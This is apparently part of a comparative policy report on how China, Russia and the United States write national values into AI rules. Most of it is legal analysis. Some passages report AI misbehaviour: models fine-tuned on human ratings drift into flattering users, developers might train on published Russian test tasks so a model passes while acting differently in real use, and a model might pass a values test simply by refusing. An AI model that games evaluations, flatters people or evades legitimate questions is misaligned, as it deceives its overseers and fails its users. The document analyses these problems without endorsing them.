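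The final text covers only "continuous" emotional interaction, such as care, companionship and support. It exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only where those services "do not involve continuous emotional interaction". An airline's cheerful assistant is clearly exempt, but a homework tutor that remembers a pupil's quarrels with her mother and asks about them every afternoon may not be.

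Neither version defines "continuous" by a number of days or messages. Zhang interprets the rules as covering a service only if it aims to establish and maintain an emotional relationship, so a voice or a personality isn't enough. But Zhang doubts that regulators can sort services this way, since people also become dependent on general assistants such as ChatGPT. Users can start confiding in a product sold for writing emails without any decision by the company.

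This objection is serious, and the condition in the exemption answers only part of it. The Measures formally cover a general chatbot that has become a companion in practice, but the company makes the first judgement about its own product and has a strong incentive to call it a work assistant.

Dong and Wang (董慧娟, 汪彬, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of human-like AI interaction services"), also find the central concepts poorly defined and say the Measures leave it unclear who is regulated. The draft defined a provider as any organisation or individual that offers such a service, but the final text drops the definition. This matters when, for example, a toy company puts another firm's model inside a talking bear and one of the two has to contact a parent. Dong and Wang propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and a definition of the services that combines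 a general description with a list of examples.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the rules cover foreign apps. Jia and Long thought the draft's wording could cover services offered from abroad to people in China. Latham & Watkins think the final Measures probably don't reach offshore providers because, unlike the 2023 Measures, they don't mention such providers. The phrase about serving the public within China is the same in the draft and the final Measures, so the drafting history doesn't settle the question.

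### The core socialist values in the draft and in the final text

The draft mentioned the core socialist values twice. Draft Article 6 encouraged providers to expand into areas such as culture and companionship for the elderly, and to build "an application ecosystem consistent with the socialist core values". Draft Article 10(1) required datasets that fit the values and reflected fine traditional Chinese culture. The list of banned content in draft Article 7 included threats to national security, illegal religious activity and rumours, but did not mention the core socialist values or historical nihilism.

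The final text omits the ecosystem clause. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* translates the new Article 6, in which the state supports home-grown algorithms and chips and encourages services for culture, children, the elderly and "special groups". Providers lose nothing they could have relied on, since the old clause was only an encouragement and carried no penalty. The change does spare them some uncertainty, because a company that wanted official favour might have felt obliged to produce an ecosystem of virtual companions consistent with the twelve values, and nobody had explained what that would look like.

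Article 8(1) of the final rules forbids providers to generate content that runs counter to the core socialist values or propagates historical nihilism. It also bans incitement to subversion, terrorism, obscenity and many other kinds of content. The 2023 Measures require providers to uphold the values in their conduct generally. Under the new rules, an official can also treat a single reply as a breach. Providers therefore have to catch such replies before users see them, and Latham & Watkins expect companies to do so by checking their training data, filtering output and moderating content.

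A companion's small talk doesn't contradict any of the twelve values. Fiction, which is a large part of what these apps sell, is more difficult. A user might want to talk to a character who is a landlord's son in 1950 and hates the land reform. The character would be historically plausible, but his opinions would be close to what the Party calls historical nihilism. Article 8 makes no exception for what fictional characters say, so a cautious company would leave him out of its catalogue or write the character so that he comes to support the reform.

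Final Article 8 applies only to providing the service, whereas draft Article 7 also applied to using it and covered spreading content as well as generating it. A user who prompts an AI companion to make an unpatriotic remark therefore doesn't breach the final article, though the 2023 Measures still require users to uphold the values.

The final clause on training data is easier to satisfy than the draft version. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）* (2025), the Chinese text of the draft, requires datasets that *tixian*, or reflect, traditional culture. The CAC had dropped this verb when it finalised the 2023 Measures. Read strictly, the draft requirement would have excluded a lot of useful material that doesn't reflect traditional Chinese culture, such as Python programs or conversations between nurses and patients. Final Article 11(1) requires the data to have lawful sources and to comply with legislation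 and "the requirements of the core socialist values". Both example datasets could probably meet these requirements, and a provider would not need to add classical poetry to them. The final text also omits the draft's requirement that providers show their sources are traceable.

The CAC relaxed the draft's data requirement but added an output ban that the draft had lacked. In 2023, its changes to the value clauses had largely softened them.

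### Whether anyone can test a dataset for values

Geopolitechs wrote that turning the draft's dataset clause into concrete compliance measures would be "a major challenge". The final wording drops the part about traditional culture, but most of the problem remains. A model's pre-training data can run to billions of documents, so software has to do nearly all the checking. Software can find banned words fairly easily, but it is much worse at determining whether a novel about a corrupt county official undermines or defends the rule of law.

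The Measures also do not make clear whether every document must meet the values' requirements or only the collection as a whole. If every document must, a provider would have to discard most foreign journalism about China and many Chinese novels. If the collection must, the provider needs a way to assess it as a whole, which the Measures do not give. A company could borrow the sampling check in the national standard GB/T 45654.

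Article 11(3) makes the literal reading harder still, because it requires providers to make their output safer through negative sampling and adversarial training. In negative sampling, a developer shows the model examples of what it should not produce. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model with hostile prompts and trains it to withstand them. Both methods need bad material, so a developer who wants a model to recognise historical nihilism has to collect examples of it. On a strict reading of Article 11(1), those examples would themselves be unlawful training data. Officials surely don't intend this result, but the conflict suggests that nobody has worked out the test in detail.

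Article 11 covers fine-tuning as well as pre-training, and companies like to fine-tune companions on real conversations with users. A provider that does so has to make sure that these conversations, including what users confided, meet the requirements of the core socialist values. It would presumably delete the conversations in which people said they had lost faith in their country, and the companion would then be trained on fewer examples of how to talk to them.

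Officials do not appear to have directly answered the doubt about the dataset test. The closest response came from Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, who told Xinhua that the next steps should include more detailed supervision and supporting standards (*人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, 2026, "New rules on human-like AI interaction services take effect"). Xin similarly argues that the principles of the Measures as a whole need to become "executable and auditable technical code".

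The CAC left companies to interpret the values test, but after a complaint it changed another data rule into one they could follow. The draft barred companies from training models on any conversation with a user unless that user gave separate consent. Geopolitechs objected that nearly all Chinese consumer products used such data by default and let people opt out, and that requiring separate consent would make the data almost impossible to get. The final Article 16 requires separate consent only for conversations that count as sensitive personal information.

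### Values about human relationships

Article 14 bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and other "virtual intimate relationships" for everyone under 18, even with a parent's permission. A provider could therefore satisfy all twelve core socialist values and still break these rules, for example by offering a virtual boyfriend to a fifteen-year-old.

The CAC's draft was milder and would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's explicit consent. A state media commentary, *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* (2026) ("Strictly forbid virtual intimate relationship services for minors"), defends the outright ban. It argues that a partner who grants every wish keeps young people in a comfort zone, wastes their study time and leaves them helpless when a real relationship goes wrong. It also points out that existing youth modes were often a formality, because apps didn't require proof of identity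 and teenagers easily got round them. The second argument is a better reason for improving age checks than for a total ban, which depends on the same checks to work.

For older people, the CAC moved in the opposite direction. The draft prohibited services that simulated an elderly user's relatives, which would have stopped a widow from talking to an imitation of her husband. The final text drops this prohibition. Article 15 only requires providers to give older users guidance, warnings and prompt help, and Article 6 encourages companionship for the elderly. The rules therefore treat a widow's imitation husband more leniently than a teenager's imitation boyfriend. The government seems to think that teenagers still have to learn how to live with people, and that older people are lonely partly because they get too little care.

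Two other provisions apply to users of every age. Article 10 bars providers from making it an objective of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. The draft used the term "design objectives". The final term, "service objectives", perhaps better fits companies that run a companion on another firm's model and designed little of it themselves. The ban concerns the company's aims, so a provider is not in breach merely because a pensioner has no one to talk to except its chatbot. But a company that sets its engineers a target of more minutes per user per day, as many consumer apps do, would be creating evidence against itself. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by Xinhua, expects the Measures to push firms away from maximum immersion and "stickiness" for this reason.

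Article 8(5) deals with excessive flattery, which the draft did not mention. It is unclear how much an official has to prove. The Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), reads like a single chain, in which the provider panders to users, which makes them dependent and damages their real relationships. On this reading, a chatbot that is merely sycophantic is lawful, and a regulator would need to know about the user's life offline, which the company's logs show only in part. If each element is a separate offence, flattery alone is enough, and most chatbots risk breaking the rule, because developers who fine-tune a model on people's ratings tend to get one that agrees with people, since people rate agreement highly. Zhang asks how companies could carry out these bans technically, and Article 8 gives them no threshold.

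The rules rest on a judgement that friction with other people is good for you. In a commentary, Dong Bihui contrasts the "complete obedience" of an AI companion with a real world full of friction, and insists that technical innovation is never neutral about values. Many people with no interest in the core socialist values would agree about the friction. Geopolitechs gives the best counterexample, a 16-year-old whose only outlet for stress is a virtual companion they have had for several years. The draft would have let a parent have the whole chat history deleted over the teenager's objection. The final text drops the parent's right to request deletion, but the teenager would still lose the companion if it were a virtual boyfriend.

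Dong and Wang instead criticize the Measures for identifying vulnerable people by age alone. A depressed 30-year-old, for example, gets only the general protections. They would add mental condition to the criteria, but providers would then have to find out which users are depressed.

### What a provider must do, from training data to penalties

Before anyone uses its companion service, a company must screen its training data for lawfulness and values, clean and label the data, guard against tampering, make the data more diverse, and assess the safety of any synthetic data (text that another model wrote). It must inspect the data routinely afterwards. It also needs internal systems for ethics review, content management and emergencies, with enough moderators and technical tools for the size of the service.

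Article 16 requires providers to protect users' conversations with encryption and access controls. Providers may not pass conversations to third parties unless the user agrees or a law allows it, and they must let users copy or delete their chat records.

When a user signs up, the provider must ask for necessary details such as age, a guardian or an emergency contact. These details matter for the crisis duties in Article 13. If a user shows extreme emotions, the system must promptly produce soothing words and encourage the person to seek help. If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The duty on financial losses is presumably meant to address fraud.

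The draft went further than the final rules and required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. Geopolitechs regards the removal of this duty as pragmatic, and a small company would struggle to keep trained staff on duty overnight. Without it, the same software may keep talking to a suicidal person while somebody tries to reach a relative. Any version of the duty also requires the provider to monitor intimate conversations closely, even though Article 13 requires it to protect privacy while doing so. Xin lists the proper limit of such intervention among the questions regulators have not yet settled.

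The rules also set smaller duties for everyday use. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and remind them again with a pop-up or something equally visible if they show signs of dependence. The two-hour reminder only has to mention the time, whereas the draft would have required it to tell people to pause. Article 19 requires an easy way to exit. When a user asks to leave, by button, voice or keyword, the service must stop promptly and must not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This rule is well suited to the guilt-inducing chatbots Xin describes, and an inspector could test it more easily than the rule on flattery.

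Providers must also have a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. They must let guardians receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent even for human-like services that involve no virtual intimacy. Providers must take effective measures to identify minors and must allow appeals from anyone identified as a minor, which would help adults identified by mistake.

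A provider that launches a human-like interaction service, or adds such a function to an existing service, must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial office of the CAC. It must do both again when new technology changes the service substantially, when national security or public interests may be at risk, or when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Officials at provincial level or above can also demand an assessment at any time.

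Article 23 lists what the assessment should focus on: security measures, training data, the handling of crises, the number and ages of users and how long they use the service, protection for the young and the old, complaints, and the correction of known problems. The list doesn't name the core socialist values. The item on training data covers them, and the general item on security measures may too, so a provider could write most of its report about user protection. Provincial officials review the reports on paper each year and can inspect a company's premises if they think it necessary.

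Article 25 makes app stores enforce some of the requirements. They must check whether a companion app has completed its assessment and algorithm filing, and must refuse, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules. These checks also apply to small developers that regulators may never inspect.

The final rules set their own fines, which the CAC's December draft did not. As under the 2023 Measures, regulators apply the penalties in existing law where there are any, and otherwise warn, criticise or order corrections. The new rules also let them make the provider stop registering new users. If the provider refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious, regulators must order the service to stop and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If a violation has harmed someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (up to about 30,000 US dollars).

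Geopolitechs describes this as much stronger enforcement. It is stronger than the draft, whereas in 2023 the CAC removed a fine between the draft and the final text. But a freeze on new accounts would matter far more to a company with a million users than a fine of 200,000 yuan. The scale also suggests priorities within the Measures, since a companion that contradicts the core socialist values but harms nobody falls in the lower band, unless another law punishes the same words more heavily.

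### Digital virtual humans and the standards still to come

A week before it issued the final Measures, the CAC published draft rules on digital virtual humans, the animated figures that read the news, sell products on livestreams or greet visitors to government websites. Tang, in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (2026), reports that the CAC took comments until 6 May. According to Huang Chunlin (黄春林, 2026), in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* ("The new digital human rules and what they mean for retail"), the draft defines a digital virtual human as a figure that exists outside the physical world, simulates a person's appearance and is driven by either a real person or a computer. The figure must also have features such as a voice, behaviour, a personality or the ability to interact.

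The two sets of rules therefore overlap only partly. A virtual newsreader would come under only the draft, because it has a face but no continuing relationship with anyone. A virtual boyfriend who exists only as text would come under only the Measures, and an animated one would come under both. Like the Measures, the draft would ban virtual intimate relationships for under-18s, and it would also require a prominent "digital human" label, according to Tuoi Tre News' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026).

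Much of the draft concerns a different problem, the theft of people's faces and voices. CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) traces this concern to the rights over name, image and reputation in the Civil Code. Chen Bing (陈兵, 2026), in *构建良性治理生态,促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* ("Building a healthy governance ecosystem for digital virtual humans"), explains that the draft forbids modelling a real person without consent. The draft divides responsibility among technical suppliers, service providers, users and the platforms that carry the content, and holds whoever actually controls the virtual human finally responsible. This division is clearer than the one in the Human-like Interaction Measures and close to what Dong and Wang want in those Measures.

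It is unclear whether the draft repeats the core socialist values clause. Chen Bing lists distorted values among the risks of virtual humans and describes the draft as applying the general principles of the 2023 Measures to this setting, but doesn't mention such a clause. Without one, the provider of a virtual human that runs on generative AI would still have to uphold the values under the 2023 Measures. The omission would matter more for a virtual human driven by a human performer, because AI doesn't generate the performer's words. In early August 2026 the rules were still a draft, and Chen Bing was urging the government to put them into effect soon.

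Duan and colleagues (段志超等, 2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* ("The main line of regulation and the limits of compliance for human-like AI"), describe these documents as layers. The Measures cover the interaction, the draft covers the virtual figure, and industry ministry standards cover humanoid robots. The bottom layer is the set of ethics review rules that the government issued in spring 2026. According to Latham & Watkins, those rules require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees. Outside experts must also review some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health.

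China has no technical standard for emotional interaction yet. Article 6 of the Measures commits the state to developing standards for these services, and Fan called for them on the day the Measures took effect, but without naming a particular standard or giving a date. Beijing's market regulator has drafted a local standard, *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求* ("Security technical requirements for virtual digital human"), but it is not about emotional ties. Until a national standard exists, each provider has to decide how much flattery is excessive and when a dataset meets the requirements of the core socialist values, and defend those decisions to provincial officials who also have no standard to apply.

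## Russia and other states that require national or traditional values

Russia's AI law requires a developer to show that its model complies with the seventeen traditional Russian spiritual and moral values only if the developer wants the state to recognise the model as "sovereign" or "national". These two legal statuses bring state support, easier access to training data and possibly a protected market. The requirement covers far fewer models than China's, which obliges any company that offers a chatbot to the public to uphold the twelve core socialist values.

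### The official case

President Vladimir Putin has argued for Russian AI models at AI Journey, a conference run by the state-controlled bank Sber. In 2023 he called the dominant Western models "xenophobic", accused them of cancelling Russian culture and asked for models rooted in Russia's own traditions, according to Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023). By November 2025 his main worry had shifted to dependence on foreign AI. TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies* quotes his warning that generative models influence people's worldviews and can end up "shaping the semantic space of entire countries".

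In a speech on 26 November 2026, Putin said that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests them to millions of users and forms their "value code", according to Vesti's *Путин предупредил об угрозе навязывания чужих ценностей через нейросети* (2026) ("Putin warns of the threat of foreign values imposed through neural networks"). He said Russia should therefore set its own standards for how domestic models behave. He also asked public bodies and scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training. Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026) ("Putin calls for training AI models on domestic values") reports that he described this as a matter of the sovereignty of "our thinking".

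The first step of this argument is sound, since foreign developers make choices that shape a model's answers. But this applies to Chinese developers as much as to American ones, and much of Russian AI is built on Chinese work. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro with the trained weights of Qwen, a Chinese open model, and that T-Bank and the telecoms group MTS also build on Qwen. Sber trains its model GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers say the architecture is modelled on DeepSeek's. A Russian chatbot built on Qwen may well have inherited answers that Qwen's developer tuned for a Chinese regulator.

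Some observers think that when officials talk about traditional values, they are really talking about defence. In *AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security Logic* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the analyst Anna Varfolomeeva traces the policy to the Moscow protests of 2011, which convinced the Kremlin that Western values could destabilise the regime. The 2014 military doctrine classed attempts to undermine Russia's "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions" as a military threat. Officers writing in the defence ministry's journal have since described the formation of values as a battlefield. Varfolomeeva also cites Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, who told a forum in 2024 that GigaChat and ChatGPT have "a different understanding of good and evil".

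Varfolomeeva's article appeared in May 2026, when the government was still proposing to restrict foreign models in the name of traditional values. Lawmakers dropped the ban on cross-border AI a few weeks later, which suggests they did not see ChatGPT mainly as a weapon. But they may have given up little by dropping it. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* notes that the best-known American models already don't work from Russian internet addresses, so Russians usually reach them through VPNs.

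### The list of seventeen

The official list comes from a presidential decree, *Указ Президента РФ от 09.11.2022 N 809* (2022), which approves the foundations of state policy for preserving and strengthening these values. The decree is based on a 2014 law about strategic planning. Planning documents mainly guide officials, and only later laws turned the list into conditions for companies. The legal article *Consolidation of traditional values in the legislation of Russia* notes that Russian legislation had not directly set down moral values before. It describes the decree as a continuation of the 2020 constitutional reform and its search for a "national identity".

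Several of the seventeen values could appear in a liberal constitution: life, dignity, human rights and freedoms, justice, humanism and mercy. Others concern a citizen's ties to the country: patriotism, citizenship, the unity of Russia's peoples, historical memory and continuity between generations, and service to the Fatherland with responsibility for its fate. The rest describe a good life: a strong family, creative labour, high moral ideals, collectivism, mutual help and respect, and the priority of the spiritual over the material.

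These values can easily conflict. Suppose a nurse in Kazan asks a chatbot whether to take a well-paid job in Dubai or stay near her elderly parents. A strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material are reasons for the chatbot to recommend staying, while freedom is a reason to lay out the options and let her choose. The list doesn't determine which answer is correct, so somebody has to decide.

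The same list already applies to films under a law that took effect on 1 March 2026. The law relies on the decree and does not define the values, as Bondarev explains. Anyone can send the Ministry of Culture a link to an online film and complain that it discredits traditional values. An expert council then has 20 working days to review it. If the council agrees, the ministry informs Roskomnadzor, the media regulator, and the platform has 24 hours to remove the film. In March the council still had no named members. The ministry can also refuse or revoke the certificate that a film needs for distribution, and on 4 March it refused one to *Nuremberg*, a 2025 American film.

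Platforms had started cutting content before the law took effect. The channel TNT cut scenes of drug use from *Anora*, and the streaming service Amediateka deleted Volodymyr Zelensky from a Russian series. The media group Gazprom-Media spent several hundred million roubles on an AI system that flags doubtful content, including references to drugs and alcohol. These cases are imperfect evidence about the values list, because companies had other reasons to worry about drugs and Ukrainian politicians. But they suggest that Russian media companies would rather cut too much than argue with a regulator about what a vague rule means.

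### From the March draft to the July law

The Ministry of Digital Development consulted on its first draft from 18 March to 15 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026). The draft covered the whole AI market, and the law firm KKMP describes separate duties for model developers, system operators, service owners and users. www1.ru (2026) reported that the draft would have required labels on all AI-generated content and created three categories of approved model ("sovereign", "national" and "trusted"). The ministry planned to bring the law into force in September 2027.

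The values clause in this draft was far more intrusive than the one that became law. Article 4 set out the full list of values, and according to T-invariant, developers of sovereign models would have had to fine-tune them to reinforce traditional values, so the draft prescribed part of the training process as well as the result. It also made developers liable for unlawful output they should have foreseen, unless they had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent it. It barred users from bypassing a model's safeguards.

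Lawyers and companies criticized the draft on several grounds. The Russian bar association said it focused too much on state control and too little on business. The presidential council on civil legislation objected that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kuteynikov and Popovets thought the draft read as if several interest groups had each written a part without consulting the others.

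In June the government replaced the draft with a much narrower bill on supporting AI development, which reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 25 June. The Duma held the first reading on 7 July and the other two on 8 July. The text it passed has 13 articles and makes labelling optional. It contains no ban on cross-border AI, no "trusted" category and no special rules on liability for AI output. www1.ru covered the change under the headline *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

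The upper house approved the law on 17 July, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ. Its general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and the duties of developers of sovereign and national models begin on 1 March 2027, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

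The values remain in two places. The first is a list of principles for AI regulation, which includes technological independence, human rights and "consideration and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) notes that lawmakers kept this phrase despite questions about it, although they accepted some of the companies' other objections. Like a Chinese purpose clause, such a principle does not require a company to do anything definite. The second place is the set of conditions for sovereign or national status, where the values can determine whether a developer gets the status it wants.

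### What the statuses require and bring

The law applies to large foundation models, which are general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Thotahewage and Tarasenko give YandexGPT, GigaChat, Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. The threshold is low enough to include some small open models that companies run on their own hardware. The law does not cover narrow systems, such as one that recommends products on a website.

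Both statuses require a Russian developer. According to Denuo, this means a company where the Russian state, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, control more than half of the votes. The model must process users' requests in data centres that are in Russia and belong to Russian companies.

Sovereign status requires a Russian company to develop the model entirely by itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, starting from the initial weights. National status allows foreign components, including another company's model, if they carry an open licence. In June, an industry source told the news outlet RBC that Sber's model met the criteria for sovereign status and Yandex's met those for national status, Meduza reported.

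Putin's argument about foreign values ought to matter most for national status, because the developer may be starting from a model that a foreign company trained. The ministry's draft rules from November 2026 would require the developer of a national model to control the model's essential characteristics and to be free to retrain it, even in ways that change how it behaves. That condition is sensible, but a developer who can change a model's values may still not know what they are.

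A developer with either status can apply for state support, which may include money, property and guarantees. It may also train on copyrighted works without asking the owners, as long as it obtained its copies legally or the works are openly available. This copyright exemption could be worth more than a grant. But a developer has to train a model before anyone can test its values, and it isn't clear what happens to the exemption if the model fails.

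The bill's explanatory note suggests that the government will mainly reserve state information systems for models with a status, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list may be broader. If so, the values check would become a condition of access to whole sectors. Systems that already use another model on 1 March 2027 may keep it until 1 September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia.

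Officials present the check as voluntary, according to BFM's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) ("In Russia, AI can be tested for spirituality and morality"), and legally it is. But four companies lead Russian AI development (Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and MTS), and Kuteynikov and Popovets observe that all of them depend on the state for licences, contracts and goodwill. The state controls Sber, and government-approved investors now own Yandex. All four companies seem very unlikely to decline the test on principle.

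### Who will check a model's values

The government took several months to propose a checking procedure. In August the ministry was working on a plan with the FSB, Russia's security service, and FSTEC, which handles technical security and export control. Accredited laboratories would have tested the models with questions and tried to bypass their safeguards, and the ministry would have made the final decision. In October Tatyana Matveeva, who heads the president's department for information technology, said the rules were still being written. Rossiyskaya Gazeta quotes her as wanting models to match "national cultural, spiritual values".

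Draft rules that the ministry published in late November would give the testing to one body, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences. According to Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) ("The digital ministry has drawn up rules for regulating and developing AI in Russia"), a developer with a report from the institute would apply to the ministry, which would check the documents and send them to the security agencies for approval. A government commission on digital development would then decide, and the ministry would enter successful models in a public register.

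TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) ("The digital ministry has drawn up rules for checking AI models against traditional values") describes the test. The developer must disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, prove that its servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access to the model's API, the interface other software uses to send it questions. The institute then gives the model a set of test tasks and compares its answers with reference data. It may use other AI models as graders. The federal budget pays for all this.

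Whoever writes the reference data will largely decide what the seventeen values mean for AI. If the reference answer to the nurse in Kazan tells her to stay with her parents, a model that sets out both options neutrally might lose marks. The same model would pass if the reference answer were neutral, and the values would hardly have affected it. An AI grader's training also affects how it judges an answer.

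Under the draft, the institute would also have to publish the test tasks and update them, though no more than once a year. Publication would let outsiders see, perhaps for the first time, what officials think collectivism requires of a chatbot. It would also let developers train their models on the exact questions, so a model could pass the test and still answer quite differently when users phrase the same questions in their own words.

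Neither outlet mentions a pass mark or a rule on refusals. If the Russian test, unlike China's GB/T 45654, counts a refusal as a compliant answer, developers will be able to pass easily by making their models refuse, and users will learn less. When T-invariant asked Yandex's assistant Alice about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel caught up in the state's campaign against LGBT content, Alice typically replied that it didn't know enough to answer. When asked indirectly, it began to discuss the book until a filter cut it off.

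The rules were still drafts at the start of December 2026, and the ministry hopes to bring them into force on 1 March 2027. According to sl.legal, the law makes companies liable for violations, but the authorities haven't yet introduced specific sanctions. For now, a developer whose model fails the values check would simply not get the status.

### Objections to the law and the ministry's answers

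Economists at the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow research centre, objected that developers could not tell in advance whether their systems would comply. They also warned that officials would have wide discretion and therefore opportunities for corruption. In 2025, the HSE Centre for Religion and Law had made a similar complaint about the film rules, predicting "subjective and potentially arbitrary decisions".

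The November drafts partly address this. They name the tester, set out the order of decisions and provide for publishing the test tasks, which makes it harder to fail a model arbitrarily. The ministry also stresses that it wrote the package with the IT industry, and it calls the institute an independent laboratory. The institute is independent of the developers, but it belongs to a state academy and would use state money for this work. The security agencies and the commission also have a say after the test, so a developer with a good report could still be turned down.

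T-invariant raises a technical objection that better procedure won't fix. A language model treats Ukrainian and Russian soldiers alike as patriots defending their homeland, and the texts it learned from describe them in much the same words. Fine-tuning can teach the model to distinguish them, but not reliably, so developers will keep adding filters that block whole topics. Companies also have reason to rely on filters because the authorities keep changing what they forbid. The objection seems right about the most sensitive political subjects, but it applies less to questions about family or work, where a developer can fairly easily train a model to take a certain tone.

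Kuteynikov and Popovets argue that the law does more to support and control AI companies than to manage the risks of AI. They doubt that it addresses the industry's real weaknesses. Export controls keep advanced Western chips out of Russia, and Russian replacements are years away. The leading Russian models are absent from international rankings and rank well outside the top ten on Russian-language ones. The ministry replies that the rules will make AI services safer and create the conditions for Russian technology to develop. State data and free use of copyrighted text should help developers, but a values test does not make a model more capable.

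The Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* calls Russian AI policy an instrument for imposing state ideology and propaganda. The law as signed gives the state less direct control than that implies, because a developer can lawfully offer a model without submitting it to the test. How fair the description is will depend on the reference answers and on how many uses the government reserves for approved models.

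### An approach for export

Other countries may also use this system. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) argues that the law puts domestic models under state control and that Moscow now wants to sell the same approach to other governments.

A foreign government could replace Russia's list of values with its own and keep the state-funded laboratory, the public register and the status that gives access to government work. It could hardly adopt the list unchanged, since one of the seventeen values is the unity of the peoples of Russia. National status would suit countries where no company can train a large model from scratch, because a local firm could adapt an open Chinese or American model and submit it for testing. The government would only need enough public contracts to make local developers want the status, and wouldn't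 have to ban ChatGPT or block anything.

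## United States: truth-seeking and neutrality as conditions of federal purchase

The US federal government, like Russia's, attaches its values to public money, but it does so as a customer. A developer can sell the American public a chatbot with any opinions it likes. Federal agencies, however, may buy a model only if its developer followed the Unbiased AI Principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, which President Trump set out in Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Agencies judge compliance mostly from the vendor's documents, and the model doesn't need prior approval from a government laboratory.

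### The administration's case

The order assumes that Americans of all ages will use AI to learn and find information, and will therefore need reliable answers. It argues that answers become less accurate when developers build a social agenda into a model. It gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

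The rest of the argument is that even if the federal government leaves private sales alone, it should not spend taxpayers' money on a product that puts ideology ahead of accuracy. An agency that buys a road map expects it to be accurate, and nobody thinks this restricts mapmakers' freedom.

The argument works well for the pictures of Vikings, because a picture that gets history wrong is a bad product regardless of politics. It is weaker for the answer about a nuclear apocalypse, which was a strange moral judgement, not a factual mistake. An agency that rejects a model for that answer is judging the model's values.

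The claim that the order leaves private speech alone is correct about its text, which places no duty on companies that never sell to the government. But Trump hoped for a wider effect, and Axios quotes him inviting "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism". Companies also save money by training one model for everybody, so a federal contract could influence what the public gets. Critics see a First Amendment problem in that kind of pressure.

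### What the principles require

Truth-seeking applies when a user wants facts or analysis. The model must answer truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle doesn't cover a request for a short story about a female pope, since the user isn't asking what happened.

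The neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The ban on encoding judgments covers only what developers do "intentionally." A model may lean to one side because its training texts do, or because the people who rated its answers did. A developer who did not intend this has not broken the ban. It is less clear whether such a model "manipulates" its responses, although that verb also suggests a purpose.

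The order's description of DEI covers both conduct and ideas. The conduct includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how a model represents the races and sexes, and discriminating by race or sex. The description also covers the "incorporation" of certain concepts, including critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. It appears in the order's purpose section, not in the principles, but an official could still use it to decide what counts as a dogma, as with a Chinese purpose clause.

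An economist at the Labor Department might ask a model why American women earn less than men on average. If the model mentions working hours, occupation, motherhood and unconscious bias among employers, a hostile official could call the answer DEI, because the order lists unconscious bias as a DEI concept. But if the model left out an explanation that researchers take seriously, it could fail the truth-seeking principle. The safest answer probably sets out each explanation with the evidence for it. If the economist instead asks for the best case that discrimination causes the gap, the model may argue it without reservation, because the user prompted the judgment.

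### How disclosure counts as compliance

The order told the Office of Management and Budget to let vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. That passage describes the principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments". So a vendor could apparently sell an agency a model whose system prompt favours free markets, as long as users can readily find the instruction, but would be in breach if it kept the instruction secret.

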